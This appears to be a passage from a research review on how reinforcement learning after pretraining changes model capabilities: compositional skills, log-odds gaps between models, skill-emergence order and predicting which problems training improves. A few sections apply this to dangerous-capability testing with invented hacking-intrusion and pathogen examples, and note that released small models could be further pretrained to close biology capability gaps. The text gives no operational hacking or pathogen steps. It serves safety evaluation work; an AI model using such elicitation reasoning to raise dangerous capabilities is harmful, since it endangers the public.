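| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% |

Reinforcement learning taught the third group to choose the suitable method for each kind of problem. The models with one method stayed at about 11% accuracy on the other kind, where guessing among 11 symbols would give 9%. They must therefore have earned rewards on many training problems, but most of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which contain no method for the training to strengthen.

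*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning by a group that overlaps with the one behind DELTA, trained models on pairs of mathematical skills while excluding any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but almost always failed when a solution had to combine the two. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues think the models may have failed to combine skills simply because the training never rewarded it.

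In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly, using tasks on data structures, which are ways for a program to organise data, such as lists and search trees. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list. They trained another copy for the same number of steps on sequences of operations, rewarding only the final state.

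Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences. The gains were marginal when a sequence repeated one operation, and small or absent when it mixed insertions and deletions. When separate lines of calculation had to merge, the model's accuracy quickly fell to near zero on longer problems, although it performed the single operations almost perfectly. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports the same direction of transfer on Yuan and colleagues' string tasks.

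He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on failure. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of single operations. If its single-operation training covers every situation in the same proportion as 20-step sequences do, its chance of failing a sequence is at most 20%. If some situation is five times as common in the sequences as in the training, the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits the failure rate. The reverse direction is easier because, if an early mistake ruins the final answer, a model that usually completes the sequence must usually get its first step right.

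Training on sequences still helped little with tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story into a data structure.

### More reliable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training on single steps can be enough, by the same reasoning as for the longer graph paths. If the success rate on each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, and the steps succeed independently, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%.

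By this arithmetic, a capability gap can shrink in log-odds without training on the harder task. As the success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70%, the log-odds gap between a one-step task and a five-step task falls from 5.2 to 2.4, although the gap in percentage points widens from 30 to 53. Both tasks improve only because the model becomes more likely to succeed at existing steps, so a smaller log-odds gap does not prove that it has learned a new strategy.

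Wang and colleagues tested whether models can combine skills, using four invented systems of algebra. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. Llama and Gemma also got worse at some single steps they had previously done well, because training optimizes average performance and can weaken a minority of skills.

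### Whether the model ever sampled a complete success

Most of this disagreement can be explained by whether the training ever rewarded a complete, correctly reasoned combination. It could not have done so in *OMEGA*, in the single-step half of He and colleagues' experiment, or in Yuan and colleagues' single-function training, because none of these included combined problems. But Yuan and colleagues also trained on pairs, the shortest possible combinations, starting from a model that sometimes solved even triples.

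Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the model that had no two-part examples only chains of three or more parts, so it may never have succeeded through correct reasoning. They could test this by training the same model on two-part chains first. If that also failed, the difference would have to come from something else, such as the larger model that Yuan and colleagues used. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, since Gemma was the smallest of the three models in Qu's experiment and the only one to improve without worked combinations.

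Wang and colleagues' models improved on combinations without training on any. The longer problems in that study repeat a single kind of operation, much like a long sum, which the models had probably learned to work through in pretraining. They lacked accuracy on each step. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the starting model often ignored the combination or misread how the functions fitted together. Reinforcement learning on pairs greatly reduced those errors, and 55% of the remaining failures came from mistakes on single functions.

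The explanation is easier to apply after training than before it. Qu found Gemma's rare successes only by going back to the logs, and a developer who sees no successes in 10,000 attempts cannot tell whether a model is composition-limited and about to improve, or stuck. Giving the model worked examples of the combined skills removes much of that uncertainty, but the examples have to require the combination. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* studied models writing small programs and found that performance dropped substantially when even a moderate share of the examples had a shorter solution.

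### Illustrations from dangerous capabilities

The numbers in the following cases are invented for illustration. Suppose a model solves a familiar type of hacking exercise in 2% of attempts. This case is in the amplification regime, where reinforcement learning can make the model succeed routinely. A tester who runs 200 attempts on the base model has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success, and so of learning about the risk before that training.

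As an example of the composition-limited regime, suppose an intrusion has five stages, and the model completes each one 90% of the time when a tester supplies the correct result of the previous stage. If combining the stages added no difficulty, the model would complete the whole intrusion 59% of the time. On its own, it loses track of earlier results and succeeds once in 200,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly record no successes. The developer then trains the model on long office tasks, which teach it to keep track of intermediate results, and its success rate on the intrusion rises to one in 200. A training step of 768 rollouts on hacking exercises would now contain about four successes. By the next scheduled test, the model might complete the intrusion more than half the time without having learned anything new about hacking. The transfer from string functions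 to Countdown makes this plausible, though a small puzzle is very different from an intrusion.

To illustrate the acquisition-limited regime, suppose that one of the five steps in growing a pathogen requires a laboratory technique that nobody has written down. The model plans the other four steps correctly 95% of the time and never gets this one right. Even if training raised those four to 100%, the model would still fail the whole task, so the capability should not jump, however long the developer trains on tasks that don't involve the technique. The model could still learn the technique from a document, a stronger model's answers or laboratory experiments. Trial and error could also work if the technique came down to choosing one of 20 settings and somebody were willing to run the trials. Developers who filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data are trying to put a model in this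 position.

Testers can tell the intrusion from the pathogen before any training by using a method that Qu calls the handoff curve. They give the model longer and longer opening parts of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the task. On the intrusion, the success rate would climb as the testers supplied more stages. On the pathogen, it would stay at zero until they supplied the missing technique. This test is more reliable than checking single steps, because some of Qu's models could use G only inside a longer solution and would have failed a check on G by itself.

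## The same reinforcement learning on differently pretrained models

The experiments with invented skills changed what a model knew by fine-tuning it. To measure the effect of pretraining itself, researchers have to pretrain models differently and then give each the same reinforcement learning, which several groups have done with small models. The model that did better before reinforcement learning usually did better afterwards too, but the size of its lead often changed. It changed most when one model's pretraining had touched on a skill and the other's had left it out.

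### Which pretrained method survives

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. They added worked school problems in up to three recognisable formats, each from a different dataset, to a base of mathematical documents. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with a right-or-wrong reward and counted how often each format appeared in the answers.

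Reinforcement learning usually left a model using only one format. The 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three switched to TinyGSM's Python functions within its first pass through the training questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, switched to ordinary language, even though it had used that format least often before reinforcement learning and its Python answers had been more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suspect that larger models are better able to reach correct answers in words.

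The pretraining mixture could also change which answer format reinforcement learning favored, even between models that looked similar when sampled beforehand. One small model's pretraining data included TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. It began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. Another model's data included OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It began with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model.

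Zhao and colleagues describe these results as amplification, which fits the reweighting view, since every surviving format was already in the base model's answers. The reweighting formula fits less well, because it would leave the mix of formats among the correct answers unchanged, whereas in these runs nearly all the answers ended up in one format. A drift penalty ten times stronger preserved some ordinary-language answers and prevented a small decline in pass@64, with about the same pass@1.

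Repeating one format during pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Four small models were pretrained on TinyGSM repeated one, two, four or eight times. The model with eight repetitions gained the most points on GSM8K from reinforcement learning and had the highest score afterwards. It also had the highest pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning did not raise for any of the four models. The extra repetition had increased the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to solve them on the first.

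### A gap that grew and shrank at once

After training the 1-billion-parameter models only on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues also tested them on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 competition-style questions. The table gives single-attempt accuracy. MMQA is another set of math questions and answers.

| Worked problems in pretraining | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
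| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 | 0.74 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four times) | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 | 0.43 |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 | 0.44 |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA | 34.6% | 44.4% | 9.8 | 0.41 |

No model overtook another. In percentage points, the models that started high gained about twice as much as those that started low, so the gap between the two groups grew. In log-odds, four of the five models gained almost the same amount, although their starting scores ranged from 8.6% to 34.6%. The gap between the models in the second and third rows grew from 24.8 to 31.0 points, but only from 1.67 to 1.68 in log-odds. The reweighting formula gives a constant gap in log-odds when two capabilities receive equal pressure.

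Some of this close agreement is luck, because with 500 questions each gain in log-odds is uncertain by roughly 0.2 or more. The formula also describes a single prompt, whereas these results are averages over questions that vary in difficulty and are of a kind the reinforcement learning did not use.

Whether the model with only TinyGSM fell further behind the strongest model depends on the scale. During reinforcement learning, the gap grew from 29.8 to 34.8 points but shrank from 2.35 to 2.02 in log-odds. The strongest model was 7.2 times as likely to answer correctly before the training and 4.6 times as likely after it. The shrinkage is uncertain because the weak model went from 24 correct answers to 48, and a few lucky questions would account for much of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers instead of a single one, the gap in points hardly changed,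 from 43.4 before reinforcement learning to 42.8 after.

### Partial, full and missing coverage

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining even more tightly. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models only on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, set in a zoo, a school or a film festival, and its difficulty is measured by the number of arithmetic operations. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

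In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both of the harder groups. On the familiar problems it raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations improved the reward only a little. The results on familiar problems look like Yue and colleagues' findings, and those on longer problems look more like Sun and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two teams were testing different levels of difficulty.

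They then kept the reinforcement learning fixed and changed how much of the pretraining consisted of its longest problems, those with up to ten operations. The more of these a model had read, the better it did on problems with 15 to 20 operations, both before and after reinforcement learning, so the order of the models held. The gains were uneven:

- With a 20% share of long problems, pass@128 on the hardest group rose by more than 22 points, the largest gain.
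- With the fullest coverage, the gain was modest.
- With almost no long problems, the reward barely improved during training. Zhang and colleagues give this lowest share as 0% in one place and 0.1% in another.

Measured in percentage points, the same reinforcement learning therefore narrowed the gap between the partly and fully prepared models and widened the gap between the partly prepared and unprepared ones. The narrowing may be an effect of the scale. A rise from 10% to 32% is the same gain in log-odds as a rise from 85% to 96%, though the first is 22 points and the second is 11. The widening is harder to attribute to the scale, because the unprepared model had the most room to improve.

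Zhang and colleagues also withheld a setting rather than a level of difficulty. In pretraining, their models read zoo problems with two to 20 operations but only two-operation school problems, which made up between 0% and 10% of the text. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning on about 100,000 zoo problems and 100,000 school problems of all lengths. Models whose pretraining text contained 0% or 0.1% school problems failed to transfer their skill to school problems, while those with 1% succeeded even on ones with 20 operations.

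This is the clearest case of reinforcement learning widening a gap. In a related experiment with the 1% mixture, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points once at least a tenth of its training problems came from the school. The score must have started below 24%, so the 1% model can't have been far ahead of the others before reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model received the same rewards and algorithms, and their pretraining data differed by about 1%.

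The kind of problems in the pretraining text also mattered. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, but they ranged from two operations to 20. This time the models improved on school problems even when the reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. A small number of complete examples helped more than the same amount of very simple ones, much as Qu's worked combinations helped more than separate operations.

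Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about larger models. All the pretraining runs used 10 billion tokens, so we can't tell whether the threshold is a share of the text or a number of tokens. The 1% share was 100 million tokens, which would be 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token collection. The model also had no other source of school vocabulary. A model pretrained on ordinary text would know the words from elsewhere, and few settings would be entirely new to it.

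Reinforcement learning can make up for some missing pretraining if the budget is large enough. Zhang and colleagues took the model that had read problems with up to ten operations and divided a fixed amount of compute between further text training and reinforcement learning, both mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. At one budget, a mixture did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on those problems only once the budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens of text, nearly as much compute as the original pretraining. The model also already knew every arithmetic operation it needed.

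### A larger model or more mathematics

Training on generated word problems allows clean experiments but produces unusual language models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of more ordinary text, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to each copy, so the copies differed only in how long they had been pretrained.

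Reinforcement learning worked much earlier in pretraining than most developers would try it. After 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model never saw a worked solution in post-training.

Before 10 billion tokens, however, success depended on chance. Some runs failed to improve, and the published scores come from the runs that worked. Bansal and colleagues show two runs that started from the same copy of the model at 4 billion tokens and differed only in their random seed. Their training rewards were nearly identical, but one improved greatly on GSM8K, while the other hardly gained at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. When a skill is just becoming trainable, two models with the same pretraining and post-training can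 therefore differ greatly in capability. A few lucky early successes might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

Across the copies, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues propose sampling the base model as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will be worthwhile. They gave the base model eight worked examples in its prompt. The result supports the claim that pretraining fixes the order of models, but it comes from closely related models, so it is weaker evidence about models from different developers.

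On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone fell short of the standard sequence, and Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the base model. One was to pretrain a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more points from the training, so the gap between the two models did not grow in points. In log-odds, where a point counts for more near zero, the gap would have shrunk as long as both scores stayed below 50%.

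The other way was to keep the model at 1 billion parameters and add 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, which gave it a fifth more text and roughly doubled the mathematics in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then raised its score substantially more than it had raised the score of either other model, widening any lead the added text had given it at the start. The lead from quadrupling the parameters did not change with reinforcement learning.

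More sampling during reinforcement learning did not make up for weaker pretraining. In a separate test on easy and hard GSM8K-style problems, Bansal and colleagues gave the model either 5 or 64 attempts per problem, and the final scores were similar. The model learned more from each problem with 64 attempts, but training with 5 took far less compute.

Two models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same training compute can reach quite different levels of capability after the same reinforcement learning, because one was pretrained on more text about the subject. A developer would learn more about a model's risk from the composition of its pretraining text, or from sampling the base model, than from its total training compute.

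### When supervised fine-tuning comes first

The supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes reinforcement learning can change which gaps survive. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they skipped the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised both. They call the first pattern sharpening and the second expansion, and conclude that the sharpening other researchers had found comes from the earlier fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has little left to discover.

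This goes too far as a general rule. Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' small models also skipped fine-tuning, and their pass@64 on GSM8K stayed level or fell. But their pretraining had included millions of worked answers to GSM8K-like problems. Many of Yue and colleagues' models came from the Qwen family, whose developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics in its pretraining. The deciding factor seems to be whether a model has already been trained on plenty of solutions, at whatever stage. That would fit the gains Zhang and colleagues found where coverage was partial. It would also explain why Zhao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models improved at pass@64 on the much harder AIME questions, even though their pass@1 on recent AIME questions barely changed.

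The number of attempts may also explain part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, but some base models in Yue and colleagues' tests overtook the trained ones only after a hundred or more. What looks like expansion at 32 attempts could therefore turn out to be sharpening at 1,024.

Supervised fine-tuning can also change the order. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several versions of each model, ranging from 4 to 12 billion parameters, on different amounts and kinds of worked answers, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. In one set-up with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

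When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on more examples, its scores rose substantially, but after reinforcement learning all the versions scored about the same. When they repeated the fine-tuning on the same data, the fine-tuned versions scored well above the untouched base model before reinforcement learning and below it afterwards. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, however, more fine-tuning examples raised the score both before and after reinforcement learning.

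The versions of Qwen3 shared the same pretraining, so the closing gap is compatible with pretraining determining how capable a model can become. It also shows that a single-attempt score taken halfway through post-training can be a poor guide to the outcome. Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k and the model's prediction error on worked answers it had not trained on were better predictors. This error rose when a model began to memorise its fine-tuning data. Using these measures raised the explained share of the variation by up to 50 percentage points.

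Fine-tuning also lowered scores outside mathematics. Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost four to eight points on average on six general tests, while reinforcement learning left the scores practically unchanged. A developer who trains heavily on one subject can therefore change the gap between that subject and everything else both by improving the model's performance in it and by weakening the rest.

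### Different starting models in biology

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from arithmetic and school mathematics, but Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models on three biological tasks: tracing a genetic variant through a molecular pathway to a disease, picking a drug target from five candidate genes, and predicting the function of a protein. For each task, a frozen model trained on DNA, RNA or protein data supplied the measurements, and a general language model reasoned about them. Each task had a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one, which contained new pathways, a new disease or new species.

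Fesser and colleagues compared three published language models on the drug-target task rather than pretraining their own. They used the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. These models differ in size, pretraining text and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference in pretraining. All three showed much the same pattern. Longer supervised fine-tuning kept improving scores on familiar material, while scores on the unfamiliar disease peaked early and then levelled off or fell. Reinforcement learning after that raised both. Fesser and colleagues conclude that a stronger starting model raises the level a developer can reach but doesn't change the pattern of training.

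Although the models followed a shared pattern, the gaps between them changed during training. After one pass through the fine-tuning data, Gemma was about 17 points ahead of the smaller Qwen model on both test sets. By the fourth pass, the Qwen model had gained nearly 30 points on the familiar diseases. Gemma gained about three in all of its further fine-tuning, so the Qwen model overtook it there by roughly ten points. On the unfamiliar disease, Gemma gained another 15 points during reinforcement learning and generally stayed ahead. Which model ranked higher therefore depended on whether the test resembled the training.

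On the protein task, more fine-tuning data narrowed the gap between the two Qwen models. F-max, the measure used, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a protein's functions the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right. With 4,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 0.24 on unfamiliar species and the smaller model about 0.11. With 20,000, they scored a little over 0.30 and about 0.22, so the gap fell from about 0.13 to about 0.08. The larger model then gained the most from reinforcement learning, about 0.08, which probably widened the gap again. F-max is not a success rate, so these gaps can't be meaningfully expressed in log-odds.

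Additional pretraining on general biology text also made later training more effective, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with mathematics. On unfamiliar pathways, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores by about 20 points after supervised fine-tuning and about 8 after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model started higher and gained less, so the gap between the two models narrowed.

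Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers, so a model could have done well by using a shortcut. They also began reinforcement learning from each model's best fine-tuned version, which came after four passes of fine-tuning for some models and eight for others, so the post-training was not quite identical.

The finding about biology text bears on how long a gap between two models lasts. Suppose a developer releases a small model's weights because it scores far below a larger model on a test of a worrying biological capability. Anyone can then continue pretraining the small model on published biology papers before starting reinforcement learning. If the result on unfamiliar pathways carries over, the gap would narrow by an amount that the developer could not have measured by post-training the released model alone.

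## The order in which skills appear

In most of the experiments so far, training widened or narrowed the gap between two capabilities more easily than it changed which one was ahead. None of those experiments was designed to study order, but other researchers have studied it. During pretraining, simple skills emerged in a fairly repeatable order. Across separate post-training runs from the same starting model, which hard problems the model learned to solve depended on the exact model the runs started from. Within single runs of reinforcement learning, models learned some shapes of solution before others.

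### Skills during pretraining

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during pretraining and test each copy to see when each skill appears. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this for ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 91 small tasks with exact answers. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

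They tested about 20 saved copies of each model, all from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. In their main analysis, a skill counts as emerging at the first copy that scores above 80% on its task. Skills that never pass 80% tie for last place. To compare two models' orders, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Over all 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. By a standard conversion, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models agree on which of two tasks comes first about four times in five. Copying emerged first. Simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to came next, followed by logic and simple world knowledge, and then multi-step arithmetic.

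Model size seems to have mattered more than the developer or the data. The order in which skills appeared in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model agreed better with the order in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the older Pythia family (0.92), which had different pretraining data, than with the order in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.72). A safety team that learned the order from small models therefore has some reason to expect it to change in a much larger one.

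Liu and colleagues also expected chained tasks to emerge no earlier than their parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the chained task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a first letter. The model sees a whole sentence in that task but only a single word in the chained versions, so the supposed part may have been harder. Researchers who build a warning system from simpler tasks could also misjudge which tasks are simpler.

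The agreement depends heavily on how emergence is defined. With a 50% threshold, the average correlation rose to 0.86. When Liu and colleagues instead used the first copy to reach half of the model's own best score, it fell to 0.53, and with 80% of the best score, to 0.50. They suspect that relative thresholds count trivial progress by weak models as emergence. A model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half of it at 5%, long before it can do anything useful. Safety policies use fixed thresholds, so the higher figures are more relevant. But part of that agreement comes from tasks that two models both fail throughout, because these tie for last place in both orders.

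The researchers also tried to predict when a chained task would improve without using its test scores. For each task, they averaged the network's internal state over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out chained task from the curves of tasks with similar internal states. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in the curves, depending on the model. The method can reconstruct how a model learned a skill, but its use for forecasting is limited because it requires the model to answer some of the held-out task's prompts correctly, so it can't be applied to a task the model always fails.

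The order can vary with the training text. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for 90% of the replies to check in chess games, which delayed learning to escape check. Withholding it for the same number of random moves caused no delay. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logic before ordinary text. It reached an average of 80% on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. The gains were clearest on word forms, reading comprehension and chained tasks.

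A stable order in pretraining also doesn't establish that skills can be elicited in a stable order. Liu and colleagues did no post-training, and in their ranking, two tasks that both score near zero at the end of pretraining share last place. One of those tasks could still respond quickly to reinforcement learning and the other not at all, as happened with two families of Manufactoria puzzles.

### Which problems post-training fixes

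*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examines whether a developer can tell before post-training which problems a model will improve on. The study started from two small models, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version of it that DeepSeek distilled from a stronger model. Duan collected ten post-trained versions of the base model and eight of the distilled one. Sixteen of these 18 were public models from many research groups, trained with different algorithms and data.

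Each starting model made up to 256 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, and each trained model made 64. Duan focused on problems that the starting model solved at least once but in less than a tenth of its attempts, which left 249 problems for Qwen2.5-Math and 156 for the distilled model. A run's gain on a problem is the rise in the success rate on that problem.

To find out how predictable the gains were, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged each half's gains on every problem, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Close agreement means the gains reflect something the runs have in common. The agreement also gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the runs' average gains that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. For runs with separate origins, the ceiling was 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Math, whose halves agreed at about 0.68, and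 0.89 for the distilled model.

Every run's gain is measured against the same estimate of the starting model's success rate, so an error in that estimate would make the runs look more alike than they are. When Duan used separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.84 and 0.80. The ceilings were 0.89 for both models on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, which are newer than the training data of the distilled model's runs.

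Different groups therefore tended to fix the same problems when they started from the same model. But a single run is much less predictable than the average of many. Factors common to the runs accounted for 36% of the variation in a single run's gains on Qwen2.5-Math and 28% on the distilled model. Sampling noise accounted for 7% and 5%, and the rest was specific to the run, so the starting model only partly determines the result a developer gets from training once.

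The two starting models' average gains also correlated at only 0.25 on 152 problems that both solved sometimes, but in no more than half of their attempts. If you knew which of two problems gained more on one model, you could correctly guess which gained more on the other about 58% of the time.

Duan concludes that the pattern of gains depends on the starting model, not on the problem. The two models share their pretraining, so fine-tuning on worked answers seems to have changed which problems the model later learned to solve through reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two sets of runs used different recipes and the distilled model could write answers about ten times as long. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining alone determines the order in which a model learns to solve particular problems.

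### Why earlier training runs predict better

Duan then looked for signals that a developer could measure before training. The most obvious one, the starting model's success rate, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the average gains on Qwen2.5-Math and 0.19 on the distilled model. The reweighting formula implies a stronger relationship. If training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, and that factor was no more than about 85, then among problems below 10%, those with higher starting rates would gain more points. With a factor of ten, a problem at 2% would rise to 17% and one at 8% to 47%. Some of the shortfall arises because estimates of such low rates from 256 attempts are noisy. The rest suggests that training put quite unequal pressure on problems that looked equally hard.

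A larger model's success rate on the same problem was a better signal, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.52. Duan also measured the probability the starting model assigned to a correct solution written by the larger model, both overall and at its least likely step. Together, the signals captured 24% of the predictable variation in gains on Qwen2.5-Math and 30% on the distilled model, no more than the best single signal. Labels for a problem's topic, number of steps and need for a key insight captured only 2% on the distilled model.

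An existing trained model did better. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains on individual problems.

| Predictor | Correlation, distilled model | Correlation, Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one trained model with a separate origin | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

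The trained model predicted better than the combined signals for 17 of the 18 held-out runs. Its advantage is that it has already been through similar training. Something about how the starting model handles a problem makes that problem easy or hard to improve on. Nobody has a good direct measure of it, but a training run shows its effect. Each run also has quirks, so averaging several works better. On the distilled model, the correlation rose from 0.54 with one earlier run to 0.66 with four, in a looser comparison that allowed related runs.

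This suggests that a safety team could do a small run of reinforcement learning on a new model and rank dangerous tasks by how much the model improves on them. This would take more compute than sampling the starting model, but it would measure the response to training directly. It would not work for tasks the model never solves, which Duan left out, and the ranking from a single run would reflect that run's quirks as well as what is common to all runs.

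Final success rates are easier to predict than gains. The same signals captured 58% and 54% of the predictable variation in success rates after training. On the distilled model, the starting rate correlated with the final rate at 0.57 among rarely solved problems and at 0.90 among problems the model solved more than half the time. This fits what Bansal and colleagues found for pass@k. A tester can use starting rates to tell roughly which tasks will have the highest success rates after training, but starting rates are poor predictors of which task is about to improve sharply.

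### Balanced solutions before lopsided ones

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the order in which skills appear within reinforcement learning itself. They used Countdown puzzles, where each solution must combine all the given numbers using the four basic operations. The last operation in a solution joins two parts, and four numbers can be split between those parts in three ways. To make 4, for example, (8 + 4) ÷ (5 − 2) is balanced, with two numbers on each side of the last division; (8 × 3 − 4) ÷ 5 is left-heavy, with three numbers on the left; and 24 ÷ (2 × 5 − 4) is right-heavy, with three on the right.

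Ordinary collections of Countdown puzzles contain far more sums than divisions, so a model could learn some solutions first only because it trained on them more. Park and colleagues generated puzzles from the 114 possible solution patterns with three or four numbers, aiming for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, giving most of the reward for a correct answer and a little for the right format. The table shows what share of the uses of each shape were correct on four-number puzzles, measured after training or, for the 7-billion-parameter model, at the best point in training.

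| Last operation | Shape | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

The models mastered balanced solutions first, then left-heavy ones, then right-heavy ones. The same order appeared in a small Qwen3 model, in a Llama model that had first learned the answer format, and on five-number puzzles, which the models had not trained on. That balanced solutions come first is more certain than the order of the other two shapes, which differ only slightly in the larger models and switch places in one comparison.

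Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of right-heavy solutions to planning. A model writes from left to right, so in 24 ÷ (2 × 5 − 4) it must commit to the division before it has written the complicated part. They tested this by having a model write the operation first, as in div(24, sub(mul(2, 5), 4)), which requires the same early commitment for every shape. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions mostly disappeared, though balanced solutions stayed easiest. The notation therefore partly explains why right-heavy solutions were harder than left-heavy ones.

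To test whether the puzzle itself imposed the order, they also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. On four-number puzzles, the order reversed, and right-heavy solutions appeared first and balanced ones last. They conclude that the usual order is inherent to reinforcement learning.

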